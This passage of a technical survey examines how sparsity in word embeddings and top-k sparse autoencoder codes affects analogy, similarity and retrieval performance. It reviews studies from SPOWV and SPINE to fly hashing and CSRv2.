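| queen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

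(*Human* stands here for an ordinary person without a title.) The arithmetic comes out exactly:

$$(1,0,0,1) - (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,1,0) = (0,1,0,1).$$

Subtracting *man* and adding *woman* turns off the male unit and turns on the female one, whether one starts from *man* or from *king*. *King* has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with *queen* and *man*, which each share one attribute with it, and 0 with *woman*. Merging male and female into a single signed unit also solves the analogy. The dictionary then has one fewer unit, but each word still has the same number of active units, since it activated only one of the pair before. Merging also widens the range of similarities, lowering *king* and *queen* to 0 and *king* and *woman* to −0.5.

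Now give each word a unit of its own, in the order *king, man, woman, queen*. The same arithmetic gives (1, −1, 1, 0), which has a similarity of 0 with *queen* and with every other word that was not in the question. The analogy fails, and so does every search for neighbours, because all words are equally far apart. A higher $k$ doesn't help if the extra units are private as well. With two private units per word, $k$ would again be 2 and all the similarities would still be zero. What the first code has, and the second lacks, is units that different words share. (The reconstructions could still pass the test if the private directions in the dictionary happened to form the right parallelogram.)

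Sharing in turn requires that $k$ be large enough to cover an item's attributes. If the royal and human units in the four-unit code score slightly higher than the gender units, top-1 reduces *king* and *queen* to "royal" and *man* and *woman* to "human", so *king* − *man* + *woman* gives "royal". Because evaluators exclude *king* as an answer, *queen* can still tie for first with *prince*, *duke* and every other royal word. A lenient test could count that as a success even though the code no longer separates *king* from *queen*.

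The same shortage occurs in the opening example, where $x$ and $y$ each have three strong attributes but room for only two, and each drops a different one. If $k$ is smaller than the number of attributes an item shares with its neighbours, top-k drops some of them, and small differences in the scores decide which. If $k$ is larger than an item needs, top-k fills the spare places with the next-highest scores, which does little harm to similarities as long as those scores are low. The right $k$ therefore depends on the data, and one fixed $k$ suits all items only if they have about the same number of attributes.

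A larger dictionary is no substitute. Zhang and colleagues prove that with $m$ units and at most $q$ of them per concept, the number of concepts that can each have a different set of units is at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{q}\binom{m}{j}.$$

If concepts can be represented by single units or pairs, 10,000 units can represent about 50 million concepts. But under top-k, a set of units can represent a concept only if all of them can be active on the same input, so $q$, the maximum number of units per concept, can't exceed $k$, whatever the size of the dictionary. At $k = 1$, units can't be combined at all, as in the extreme case from Gao and colleagues' footnote.

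## Word vectors: human judgements, similarity ratings and analogy tests

Researchers were making word vectors sparse and testing how this affected their meaning years before anyone trained an SAE on a large language model. Most of these experiments date from 2015 to 2023, but they still matter because several tested both the individual units and the geometry of the same vectors. The dense vectors came from GloVe and word2vec, two programs that learn from a large body of text which words occur near which others. Both give each word one fixed vector, so *bank* has the same vector in sentences about rivers and loans.

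Besides the intrusion and analogy tests, these studies use similarity ratings. People rate how alike two words are, and evaluators correlate the ratings with the similarities between the words' vectors. WS-353 has 353 rated word pairs. SimLex-999 separates similarity from association, so associated but dissimilar words such as *coffee* and *cup* should score low. Because evaluators compare the vectors with human ratings rather than with the dense space, a sparse code can score higher than the dense vectors it came from.

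### Soft penalties and the intrusion test

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used an L1 penalty in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*. Their method, which later papers call SPOWV, searches directly for a dictionary and one code per word, without an encoder, and allows negative values. They applied it to four sets of dense vectors. The table gives the average number of active units, calculated from the reported share of zeros, and the correlation with SimLex ratings, times 100. The last column comes from a variant that forbids negative values and then sets every nonzero value to 1.

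| Dense vectors | Length | Units in code | Active on average | SimLex, dense | SimLex, sparse | SimLex, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | about 270 | 36.9 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| word2vec | 300 | 3,000 | about 240 | 43.6 | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| Global context | 50 | 500 | about 10 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 18.7 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | about 67 | 28.7 | 28.1 | 28.7 |

Similarity scores rose for two sets and fell slightly for the other two. Discarding the sizes of the values did not lower the scores on average, so most of what this test measures lies in which units are active. But the codes for GloVe are sparse only relative to their length. They have about 270 active units, so a person reading a whole code would have almost as much to read as in the dense vector of 300 numbers. Faruqui and colleagues also chose the penalty and the number of units by their score on WS-353, which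 favoured settings that preserve similarity.

The number of active units can vary widely from word to word under such a penalty. Words in the global-context set have about ten active units on average, but Faruqui and colleagues report that the codes for three animals share 102. If both figures are right, some words must have far denser codes than most.

For the intrusion test they took the 25 units with the highest variance from each set, 100 dense and 100 sparse units in all, and gave each question to three judges. The judges found the intruder 57% of the time for dense units and 71% for sparse ones, where guessing would give 20%. (The text of the paper describes these figures as agreement between annotators, but its table shows that they are accuracies. Agreement rose from 70% to 77%.)

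Two years later, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained an autoencoder with 1,000 units on GloVe and word2vec vectors for 15,000 words. Its activation function limits every value to the range from 0 to 1, and two penalties make the code sparse. One charges a unit whose average activation over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A unit could avoid that charge by taking the value 0.15 on every word, which would not be sparse at all, so the other penalty adds up

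$$z_i(1 - z_i)$$

over all units. This is zero when a value is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. If training satisfied both penalties completely, a word would have at most 150 active units on average. Subramanian and colleagues call the network a "k-sparse" autoencoder, but nothing caps the count for a single word, so the sparsity is soft.

They also tried an L1 penalty in the same network. To make each unit's top words equally coherent by an automatic measure, they had to raise the penalty so high that reconstruction became poor. This is consistent with shrinkage, which their second penalty avoids by leaving strong activations at full strength.

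For the human test, they drew 300 units at random from each set of vectors. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each question, and they took the majority answer. They made SPOWV codes with 1,000 units for comparison.

| Vectors | Intruder found, from GloVe (%) | Intruder found, from word2vec (%) | WS-353, from GloVe | WS-353, from word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 22.97 | 26.08 | 66.82 | 68.42 |
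| SPOWV | 28.18 | 41.75 | 66.77 | 63.73 |
| SPINE | 68.35 | 74.83 | 64.77 | 62.79 |

Dense units did little better than chance, and SPINE units did about as well as the best in the earlier study. SPINE's similarity scores were slightly lower than those of the dense vectors. Subramanian and colleagues had 294 pairs left after excluding words outside their vocabulary, and a correlation of this size on that many pairs has a standard error of roughly three points. The drop of two points from GloVe may therefore be noise, while the drop of nearly six from word2vec is more likely to be real.

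SPOWV scored 71% in its own study and between 28% and 42% here. Dense vectors also scored far lower than in the earlier study, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the procedure. Faruqui and colleagues tested the units with the highest variance, which may well be the clearest ones, whereas a random sample includes less clear ones. Intrusion scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same method. The comparison between SPOWV and SPINE was also uneven, and each method did best at roughly what it had been tuned for. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE for coherent top words, within a limit on reconstruction error, while the recommended settings for SPOWV came from tuning for similarity.

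The number of units also matters. With 2,000 or more, SPINE's units became more coherent, but its codes did much worse as input for classifiers. Subramanian and colleagues mention the extreme case of giving each word its own unit, which makes the units easy to name but leaves all words equally far apart, so distance no longer reflects similarity in meaning.

Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, repeated the exercise on medical text. They trained dense vectors on about six billion tokens of research papers and converted the 20,000 most frequent words with both SPOWV and SPINE, again with 1,000 units. They report that the sparse vectors were far more interpretable and kept their performance in classification. They replaced the human intruder test, because few people know enough medicine to spot an intruder among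 drug names, with an automatic score of how well a unit's top words match one of 93 groups from a medical dictionary. They also tuned the methods to favour units whose top words were already neighbours in the dense space.

### Analogies suffer more than similarity

None of these three studies ran an analogy test, but Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) ran one that included several interpretable methods in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*. They trained GloVe on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 287,847 words, and made SPOWV and SPINE codes from the resulting vectors. They also tested OIWE-IPG, a variant of word2vec that allows only non-negative values, and Word2Sense, which builds sparse vectors from a statistical model of word senses and had already been trained on a corpus nearly three times as large. In the table, similarity is the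 average correlation over 13 sets of ratings. The other columns give the percentage of analogies solved, where "semantic" covers relations like *man* to *woman* and "syntactic" covers grammatical ones like singular to plural.

| Vectors | Units | Similarity | Semantic | Syntactic | All analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 0.552 | 78.94 | 64.12 | 70.99 |
| SPOWV | 3,000 | 0.538 | 64.09 | 46.26 | 54.53 |
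| OIWE-IPG | 300 | 0.519 | 19.99 | 23.44 | 21.84 |
| Word2Sense | 2,250 | 0.570 | 12.94 | 19.44 | 16.51 |
| SPINE | 1,000 | 0.207 | 17.07 | 8.68 | 12.57 |
| Şenel and colleagues' method | 300 | 0.579 | 79.96 | 63.52 | 71.15 |

The SPOWV row is the most informative because SPOWV starts from the same dense vectors as the GloVe row. Its similarity score is only 0.014 lower than GloVe's, but it solves 16 fewer analogies per hundred. Word2Sense has a better similarity score than GloVe but solves fewer than a quarter as many analogies. A representation can therefore score well against human similarity ratings and still lack the parallel offsets between word pairs that analogies need.

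The result for SPINE is probably a poor measure of the method. Its similarity score on WS-353 also fell, from 0.612 for GloVe to 0.173, although the loss in its original study was two points out of 67. Şenel and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and pointed out that the original study used only 15,000 words. A later study, described below, trained SPINE on almost 59,000 words and got 0.57 on a version of WS-353, against 0.65 for the word2vec vectors it started from. So SPINE can work with a vocabulary larger than 15,000 words, but the settings that suited the original study seem to have failed on 287,847.

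Sparsity may not be the only cause of the other losses. OIWE-IPG, Word2Sense and SPINE have the three lowest analogy scores, and all three allow only non-negative values. Analogies can still work under that restriction when words share units, as in the four-unit code for *king* and *queen*, but these methods do not guarantee that words will share units in the way analogies require.

Şenel and colleagues' own method does not use sparsity. They divided the words of *Roget's Thesaurus* into 300 groups, assigned each group to one unit, and added a term to GloVe's training objective that pushes the words of a group towards high values on its unit. The term acts directly on only about 33,000 of some 90 million learned values, but related words outside the thesaurus also gain high values on the unit because GloVe pulls them towards their neighbours. On an intrusion test with five participants, the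 average score rose from 85 to 212 correct answers out of 300. Performance on analogy and similarity tests held up because training still optimised GloVe's original objective alongside the new term.

People can thus find units coherent without any sparsity, provided that someone supplies the concepts in advance, which is a serious restriction if the aim is to discover what a network has learned. Interpretable units can also badly distort the geometry without sparsity. As a baseline in the same study, Şenel and colleagues averaged the GloVe vectors in each of the 300 groups and described every word by its inner products with these averages. The baseline scored almost as high as their own method on an automatic measure of interpretability (64.95 against 65.19, with GloVe at 29.23), but its accuracy on semantic analogies fell to 12.35% and its similarity score to 0.252. It still uses all 300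 values, so the damage must come from the choice of axes. The averages presumably overlap a good deal, which distorts inner products in the same way as a dictionary whose directions are not perpendicular.

### Cutting the number of active units

In *Sparser is better*, Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) asked how many active units a word needs. They argued that a person should be able to read a word's whole code, not just a single unit. They chose a target of about ten active units, based on psychological experiments on how many features people list for a word and how many items they can hold in memory.

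They started from three kinds of trained vectors: dense word2vec, SPINE, and SINr, which groups words that often occur together and describes each word by its links to these groups. SINr produced 4,460 units from an American corpus of 11 million tokens and 8,454 from a British one of 100 million, and they trained SPINE with the same numbers of units. Then they kept only the $k$ largest values in each word's vector, ranked by absolute value for word2vec, and lowered $k$ from 250 to 10 without retraining. This isolates the effect of the number of nonzero values better than the other studies do, since everything else about the vectors stays the same.

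On three sets of similarity ratings, the scores stayed close to their starting level as the number of active units fell to about 50. SINr's scores improved, perhaps because cutting units removes weak, accidental links. At ten units all the scores dropped, word2vec's the most, but the codes still agreed somewhat with the ratings.

Guillot and colleagues were surprised that word2vec still worked with only 50 values kept per vector, since nobody designed its units to be sparse. The geometry of dense vectors makes this less surprising. If a vector had 300 independent Gaussian values, the 50 largest in magnitude would hold about 59% of its squared length, and the truncated vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the full one. The ten largest would hold only 21%, for a similarity of 0.46. Keeping a sixth of the values is therefore a mild change when the values are real numbers and the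 test requires only a rough ordering of word pairs.

They also set all surviving values to 1. Word2vec did very badly under this rule, as expected, because it turns large negative and large positive values into the same number. SPINE and SINr lost less, especially on the larger corpus. Scores for these binary codes rose as $k$ fell, up to a peak at 50 or 100 active units. When every active unit counts equally, weak activations affect a word's neighbours as much as strong ones, and a smaller $k$ removes the weak ones.

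A very small $k$ can discard some of a word's meanings. In one of Guillot and colleagues' examples, the three strongest SINr units for *mint* have top words about cooking, electric guitars (which sellers describe as being in mint condition) and coins. With $k = 1$, only the cooking sense would remain. The researchers didn't test whether people find the shortened codes easier to understand, and they leave a method for measuring that to future work. The claim in their title therefore rests on the similarity scores and on the plausible assumption that shorter codes are easier for people to understand.

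### A hard rule borrowed from the fruit fly

In a fruit fly's brain, smell signals reach roughly 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, and an inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active few. *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?* (Liang, Ryali and colleagues, 2021) models this circuit with 400 units, trained on about six billion tokens of web text. Each training example is a word and the words around it, and only the unit with the highest score learns from it. After training, the $k$ units with the highest scores for a word get the value 1 and the rest get 0. Training does not use $k$.

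They measured the similarity of two codes by the share of positions at which the codes agree. If two codes have $k$ active units each out of $m$, and $s$ of these are the same, that share is

$$1 - \frac{2(k - s)}{m}.$$

When every word has the same number $k$ of active units, the ranking of word pairs depends only on $s$, the number of active units a pair shares. If the number of active units varied, the ranking would also depend on that number, and two nearly empty codes would look similar because they agree on almost all their zeros. At $k = 4$, $s$ can take only five values, so many pairs are tied.

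The table gives correlations with six sets of ratings, multiplied by 100. The last row shows the average for a different use of top-k that Liang and colleagues call random expansion. This method multiplies a dense GloVe vector by a random matrix to score a larger number of units, then keeps the $k$ highest-scoring units and sets them to 1. The GloVe vectors in this comparison were trained on the same web text as the fruit-fly model and cover the same 20,000 words.

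| Test set | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 34.0 | 49.9 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| WS-353 | 43.2 | 52.1 | 55.3 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 51.7 |
| SimLex | 13.4 | 16.5 | 22.8 | 22.1 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| Rare words | 11.0 | 22.6 | 25.8 | 36.9 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| RG-65 | 24.0 | 40.4 | 51.3 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 55.8 |
| MTurk | 44.0 | 49.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
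| Average, fruit fly | 28.3 | 38.4 | 43.9 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Average, random expansion of GloVe | 24.7 | 35.6 | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.7 | 59.9 |

Depending on the test, the fruit-fly codes do best with 16 to 64 active units, and all six scores drop when the number of active units rises from 64 to 128. Chance overlap could explain this drop simply. If all 400 units were equally likely to be active, two unrelated words with 64 active units each would share about 10 of them, but with 128 each they would share about 41, nearly a third of each word's active units. The drop matches the pattern in Guillot and colleagues' binary codes.

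Random expansion keeps improving as $k$ grows. At $k = 128$ it averages 59.9, against 64.5 for the dense GloVe vectors, so a hard rule with binary values kept most of the agreement with human ratings. On another set of GloVe vectors that other researchers had trained, random expansion with $k = 128$ beat the dense originals on four of the six tests. It lost on all six with word2vec and with GloVe trained on the same web text.

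The two averages cross between 16 and 32 active units. Learned units do better below that range, presumably because each one stands for a recognisable topic, while random units do better above it because their errors average out. But a random unit is an arbitrary mixture of the dense units, so there is no reason to expect a person to be able to name it. Top-k can therefore preserve semantic geometry quite well without making the units interpretable. Liang and colleagues show word clouds for some of the learned units, on subjects such as weapons and the stock market, but they ran neither an intrusion test nor an analogy test.

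### What an analogy score measures

The large losses in Şenel and colleagues' table matter only to the extent that the analogy test measures parallel directions. One reason to doubt that it does is that the question words are usually excluded as answers. Suppose *car* and *cars* have the same vector. The difference between them is then zero, and adding it to *cat* gives *cat* again. Because *cat* is excluded, the answer is the nearest remaining word, which is very likely *cats*. This answer is scored as correct even though the representation contains no step from singular to plural. Evaluators could detect such cases by comparing the score with a baseline that ignores the first two words and answers with the nearest neighbour of the third. Şenel and colleagues report the percentages of correct answers without that baseline.

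A representation can also fail the analogy test when its directions are intact. An answer counts only if it is the nearest of almost 288,000 words, whereas a similarity test requires only a rough ordering of a few hundred or a few thousand pairs. If sparsity moves one unrelated word slightly closer to the target point than *queen*, the analogy fails even if the two steps are parallel. So part of SPOWV's loss may come from small local disturbances like those that near-ties cause. Measuring neighbour overlap on the same codes would help separate the two explanations.

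Vectors inside a language model raise a further problem because they hold much more than a word's meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies on the internal activations of Meta's Llama-2-7b. For countries and capitals, they gave the model each name after "She travelled to" and used the activation at the last token as the name's vector. They had previously identified two groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. One group copies a word's meaning and the other copies its literal form. They used each group's weights to make a matrix that extracts the corresponding information from an activation.

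On the raw activations, arithmetic such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* gave the right word 47% of the time. Applying the matrix for meaning raised this to 80%, which Feucht and colleagues describe as comparable to the model's performance when prompted with the same task. Applying the matrix for literal form raised accuracy on word endings, as in *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*, from around 30% to around 80%. The raw activations contained both kinds of parallel structure, but each obscured the other in a nearest-neighbour search.

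A low analogy score on a full vector may therefore mean only that the relation occupies a small part of the space. The same must hold for sparse codes. If an SAE has units for spelling, position and grammar as well as for meaning, the non-meaning units take up some of the $k$ active places and affect every similarity. An analogy test on all the units could then fail even if the units for meaning form perfect parallelograms. A method that happened to drop the spelling units could score higher on capital-city analogies and lower on word-ending analogies.

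*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) gives some further support to the idea that such structure lies in a small part of the space. It studies six language models on tasks like naming antonyms or capitals. In a three-dimensional space chosen for each task, the tokens of the question, the separator and the answer form distinct clusters. But these clusters concern a token's role in the prompt, and they could exist without any parallel steps between words.

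Neither of these newer studies makes anything sparse, and none of the studies in this section compares soft and hard sparsity on analogies at an equal L0. The soft methods have intrusion scores, and SPOWV and SPINE also have analogy scores. The fruit-fly codes, the clearest case of a hard rule, have only similarity scores. A fair comparison would start from the same dense vectors, give both rules the same number of units and the same average number of active ones, and use a soft rule without shrinkage, such as JumpReLU. It would also score the reconstructions, because all the results for SPOWV and SPINE come from the codes, where two near-synonyms with separate units look unrelated.

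## Search, classification and clustering with only a few active units

Fruit-fly codes with 16 to 64 active units agreed moderately well with human ratings of word pairs, but those tests covered at most a few thousand pairs. A search system turns every text or picture into a vector, called an embedding, and answers a query by returning the stored items whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. This is a harder test of the same geometry, because the right item has to be nearer to the query than every other item in the collection. Comparing millions of long dense vectors also takes a lot of computation. A code with $k$ active units is more compact, since only $k$ positions and $k$ values have to be stored. Engineers therefore have a reason to lower $k$ that is unrelated to interpretability, and they have gone as low as one active unit.

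### Random expansion in the fruit fly

In 2017, Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha proposed fly hashing, a search method inspired by the same brain circuit as the fruit-fly word embeddings. It is a version of the random expansion described earlier for GloVe vectors, in which each of $m$ units sums a small random selection of the input's $d$ numbers. Two items count as neighbours if they share many active units.

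Using only a few active units works well only if the total number of units, $m$, is large. If all units are equally likely to be active, two unrelated items with $k$ active units each share $k^2/m$ of them on average. With $k = 16$, they share 8 when $m = 32$ but fewer than one when $m = 320$, so a shared unit is good evidence of similarity in the larger code. A larger set also contains units that fit the input better. The closest of 100 random directions in a 50-dimensional space typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given input, while the closest of 2,000 has about 0.46. Items that share a closest direction therefore tend to be nearer to each other when there are more directions.

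Expansion also prevents a loss of information before the selection. Tepper, Sengupta and Willke (2020), in *Procrustean Orthogonal Sparse Hashing*, write the method as an optimisation problem. If $W$ is the matrix that computes the scores, the code is the solution of

$$\min_{h} \|h - Wx\|^2 \quad \text{with } h \in \{0,1\}^m \text{ and exactly } k \text{ ones}.$$

If $W^\top W = I$, multiplying the scores by $W^\top$ gives back $x$, so the scores contain all the information in the input, and any loss comes from selecting the active units. This condition requires at least as many units as there are numbers in the input. The fly's random matrix roughly satisfies it, apart from a scale factor. When Tepper and colleagues used a matrix that satisfies it exactly, search accuracy rose slightly but consistently.

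In *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*, Senge (2026) repeated the 2017 experiment with 10,000 vectors per dataset, treating the 200 nearest vectors in the original space as each query's true neighbours. Senge compared fly hashing with classical locality-sensitive hashing, which multiplies the input by $k$ random vectors and keeps the $k$ results. On handwritten digits with $k = 4$, fly hashing found 1.7 times as many true neighbours and scored 3.1 times as high on average precision, a measure that rewards putting true neighbours early in the list. Picking $k$ units at random instead of the strongest $k$ did no better than the classical method, so expansion alone doesn't explain the gain.

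But the advantage shrank as $k$ grew. On mixtures of odours and on GloVe word vectors, the classical method overtook fly hashing at between 8 and 16 active units, and on GloVe every method was close to chance at small $k$. Fly hashing also needs far more arithmetic. Its stronger version has $10d$ units that each add up a tenth of the inputs, which takes about $d^2$ additions, while the classical method needs $2kd$ operations. For images of 784 pixels and $k = 4$, that is 98 times as much work. When Senge gave both methods the same amount of arithmetic, the classical one did better on every dataset. Random expansion followed by top-k thus preserves neighbours well for the number of active units it uses, which matters if that number must be kept small.

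Kleyko and Rachkovskij (2025), in *On Design Choices in Similarity-Preserving Sparse Randomized Embeddings*, varied the steps before and after the expansion. They also used the 200 nearest vectors in the original space as the standard, and tested image descriptors, GloVe vectors and handwritten digits with one unit in 20 active. In almost every setting, the retrieved neighbours matched the standard more closely as $k$ rose. The best binary codes came from subtracting the dataset's mean from every vector and scaling the result to length one. Binary codes with $k$ ones all have the same length, so they can reflect the angle between two inputs but not a difference in their lengths, which scaling removes beforehand.

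Kleyko and Rachkovskij also tested codes prepared in the same way but with the surviving values kept. These codes gave the worst results of all when the researchers ranked neighbours by Euclidean distance, and some of the best when they ranked the neighbours by angle. A finding that top-k damaged an item's neighbours therefore means little unless we know which similarity measure was used on each side of the comparison.

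The distribution of connections in the random matrix mattered for GloVe but hardly at all for the other two datasets. Results on GloVe improved a great deal when every unit summed the same number of inputs instead of a randomly varying number. This is probably because the preprocessing in that test made all inputs positive. A unit with more inputs then has a larger sum for every word, and a unit that is active for nearly every word does not help to tell words apart.

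They also tried dividing the units into $k$ blocks and keeping the strongest in each. With the same $k$, this was worse than ordinary top-k, because it keeps only one unit from a block even when several of the strongest are there. But a position within a block takes fewer bits to record than a position among all the units. With 320 units and 16 of them active, top-k needs about 133 bits and the block code 69. With 133 bits, the block code can have 49 active units, and block codes using the same number of bits as top-k gave better neighbours.

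### Top-k codes in place of dense embeddings

Random units are cheap, but nobody expects to be able to name them. In 2025 Wen, Wang and colleagues introduced Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), which trains a top-k SAE on an existing embedding model and searches among its codes. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSRv2*, tested CSR down to $k = 1$ and proposed an improved version. CSR minimises

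$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\mathcal{L}(4k) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the reconstruction error with $k$ active units, and the second term penalizes the error with $4k$ active units, so that one SAE works at several values of $k$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual auxiliary term that discourages dead units. The contrastive term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ raises the inner product between the codes of two versions of the same item, such as two crops of a picture, relative to their inner products with the codes of other items.

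The main tests used e5-Mistral-7B, a language model adapted to produce embeddings of 4,096 numbers. The codes had 16,384 units. Each table cell gives the CSR result first, then the CSRv2 result. Classification is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the codes. Clustering compares groups found by an algorithm with the true labels. Retrieval scores the first ten search results. Sentence similarity is the correlation with human ratings of sentence pairs, multiplied by 100.

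| Active units | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 79.5 / 80.0 | 48.4 / 49.5 | 45.2 / 47.9 | 82.1 / 82.9 |
| 32 | 77.1 / 78.9 | 47.4 / 48.7 | 43.2 / 46.6 | 79.3 / 80.5 |
| 16 | 75.6 / 77.8 | 45.1 / 48.0 | 34.8 / 43.4 | 77.3 / 79.9 |
| 8 | 73.8 / 76.6 | 41.7 / 46.5 | 31.6 / 42.7 | 74.0 / 78.7 |
| 4 | 67.2 / 74.3 | 39.3 / 43.9 | 23.5 / 39.0 | 70.1 / 75.7 |
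| 2 | 52.5 / 71.6 | 35.2 / 41.3 | 16.1 / 37.5 | 62.9 / 73.8 |
| 1 | 28.5 / 52.4 | 24.1 / 31.5 | 6.5 / 24.7 | 48.9 / 54.5 |
| Dense original | 80.7 | 51.6 | 49.4 | 84.1 |

Lowering $k$ hurts search much more than classification. With 16 active units, CSR keeps 94% of the dense embedding's score in classification, 88% in clustering and 70% in retrieval. With two, it keeps 65%, 68% and 33%. A classifier only has to tell a limited number of categories apart, and it can learn which units to weigh heavily. A search by cosine similarity has to rank one particular document above all the others, using the codes without learned weights. Results on ImageNet photographs fit this explanation. There, a nearest neighbour counts as correct if it is any image from the right category, out of 1,000 categories. It was correct 71.2% of the time with the dense vectors and 69.2% with CSR at $k = 16$.

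The contrastive term adds little to these numbers. With 32 active units, an ordinary top-k SAE, which lacks the term, scored 42.1 in retrieval, compared with 43.2 for CSR. With eight, the scores were 30.4 and 31.6. The differences in classification were smaller. CSR's results are therefore a fair guide to how an ordinary top-k SAE's codes would perform on the same tasks.

The main alternative to a sparse code is a short dense one. Matryoshka training shapes an embedding so that its first few numbers work on their own. In classification, Matryoshka embeddings with 16 numbers scored 54.6, while CSR with 16 active units scored 75.6. In retrieval, CSR's advantage depended on the embedding model. The two scored almost the same in that comparison, 34.3 for Matryoshka and 34.8 for CSR, but on Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a stronger model, Matryoshka scored 20.4 and CSR 35.7. *Learning Sparse Representations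 of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) cites other work in which SAE codes outperformed Matryoshka embeddings in image retrieval and recommendation. One of the recommendation tests ran on a live system with on the order of 100 million items.

Guo and colleagues also tested a soft method, SPLADE, which scores every word in a vocabulary for relevance to a text. A penalty during training pushes most scores to zero. SPLADE's full codes scored 47.4 in retrieval, and keeping only the strongest 16, 8, 4 and 2 units lowered this to 39.4, 32.8, 21.1 and 11.3. CSRv2 scored much higher at each of these levels, and Guo and colleagues conclude that SPLADE is fragile when very sparse. But the original CSR, which was trained with the hard rule, scored only 34.8 with 16 units and 31.6 with 8, both lower than SPLADE cut down after training. CSR was ahead only at 4 and 2 units.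 The base models and training data differ, so this isn't a clean test of soft against hard sparsity, but it gives no evidence that training with a fixed count helps until the count is very small.

### Repairing codes with two active units

CSR collapses at two and four active units, and most of its units are dead at those settings. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues found about 70% of units dead at $k = 4$ and 90% at $k = 2$, though elsewhere in the paper they put the worst case at "over 80%" and "more than 85%". If 90% are dead, a code of 8,192 units has about 820 left, and the number of possible pairs falls from 34 million to 335,000.

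A small $k$ produces dead units because only the selected units learn from an input. In the ImageNet experiments, which used batches of 4,096 images, the average unit is active on 32 images per batch at $k = 64$ but only one at $k = 2$. A unit that starts with slightly low scores may never be selected, and its scores stay low because it never learns. CSR already included the auxiliary term, which works at moderate sparsity but did not prevent dead units at small $k$.

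CSRv2 makes three changes. The first, which Guo and colleagues call k-annealing, starts training with 64 active units and lowers the number in a straight line:

$$k(t) = 64 - (64 - k_{\text{target}})\,\frac{t}{T}.$$

Here $t$ is the time since training began and $T$ is the length of the decline, which takes up the first 70% of training. After that, $k$ stays at its target. With a target of 2, 33 units are active halfway through the decline, so many units learn to represent something before the competition becomes severe.

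The next change replaces the contrastive term's artificial pairs with real ones. A positive pair is now two texts with the same label, a query and its correct document, or two sentences that people rated above 3 for similarity. Guo and colleagues argue that when a code has only two active units, neither should encode a feature that survives cropping but is irrelevant to the task.

Finally, CSRv2 adjusts the embedding model itself, whereas CSR trains only a single layer on top of it. This helps most when one model serves several kinds of text. With CSR, a layer shared across them did noticeably worse than a separate layer for each.

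Guo and colleagues tested the changes separately. The table shows average scores over 41 text datasets.

| Method | k = 64 | k = 16 | k = 4 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 66.68 | 61.38 | 52.94 | 44.17 |
| CSR with k-annealing | 67.35 | 61.91 | 54.55 | 45.33 |
| CSR with real pairs | 67.32 | 62.95 | 56.36 | 49.05 |
| Both | 67.58 | 63.73 | 58.62 | 53.25 |
| Both, and the whole model adjusted | 68.08 | 65.22 | 61.01 | 58.34 |

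At $k = 2$, annealing alone gains only 1.2 points, although Guo and colleagues report that it reduces dead units by 70%, so dead units can't fully explain CSR's poor scores. Real pairs alone gain 4.9 points. Together, the two changes gain 9.1 points, three more than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that revived units help mainly when the training signal gives them something useful to represent. Real pairs also lower the share of dead units further, to about 20%. Adjusting the whole model adds another 5.1 points but barely changes that share.

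As an alternative to annealing, Guo and colleagues tried training for several values of $k$ at once by adding up the losses for 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 active units. At $k = 2$ this scored 61.8 in classification and 24.2 in retrieval, compared with 66.4 and 31.6 with annealing, and training took almost twice as long.

Much of CSRv2's gain therefore comes from labels, which changes what its scores mean. Training on pairs with the same label moves those items together whether or not they were close in the dense embedding, so the code is no longer trained to preserve that embedding's neighbours. The training and test data also came from separate portions of the same collections.

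Guo and colleagues tested CSRv2 on medical texts and novels that were not used in training, which gives some idea of how well the new geometry transfers. The task was to retrieve passages for answering questions, and the score averages how relevant and how complete the passages were. The dense Qwen embedding scored 61.3 on medicine and 63.7 on novels. CSRv2 scored 58.3 and 59.3 with 32 active units, and 50.6 and 57.3 with eight. The loss is moderate, and Matryoshka embeddings of the same size lost much more. The test did not include the original CSR, so the results can't show whether labels from one set of tasks helped or hurt on another.

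The labels also complicate Guo and colleagues' conclusion that extreme sparsity makes units more interpretable. They had a language model summarise the ten film reviews that most activated each unit. At $k = 64$, many units had coherent themes, but some responded to neutral words such as *I* or *today*. At $k = 2$, every active unit corresponded to either praise or criticism. But in classification tasks CSRv2 takes its positive pairs from the labels, which for film reviews are praise and criticism, so such units are to be expected. They report no human test and no scores. A unit for "positive review" is easy to name, but it gives much less information about a review than a unit for, say, complaints about the plot.

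### Broad categories and the limit of one unit

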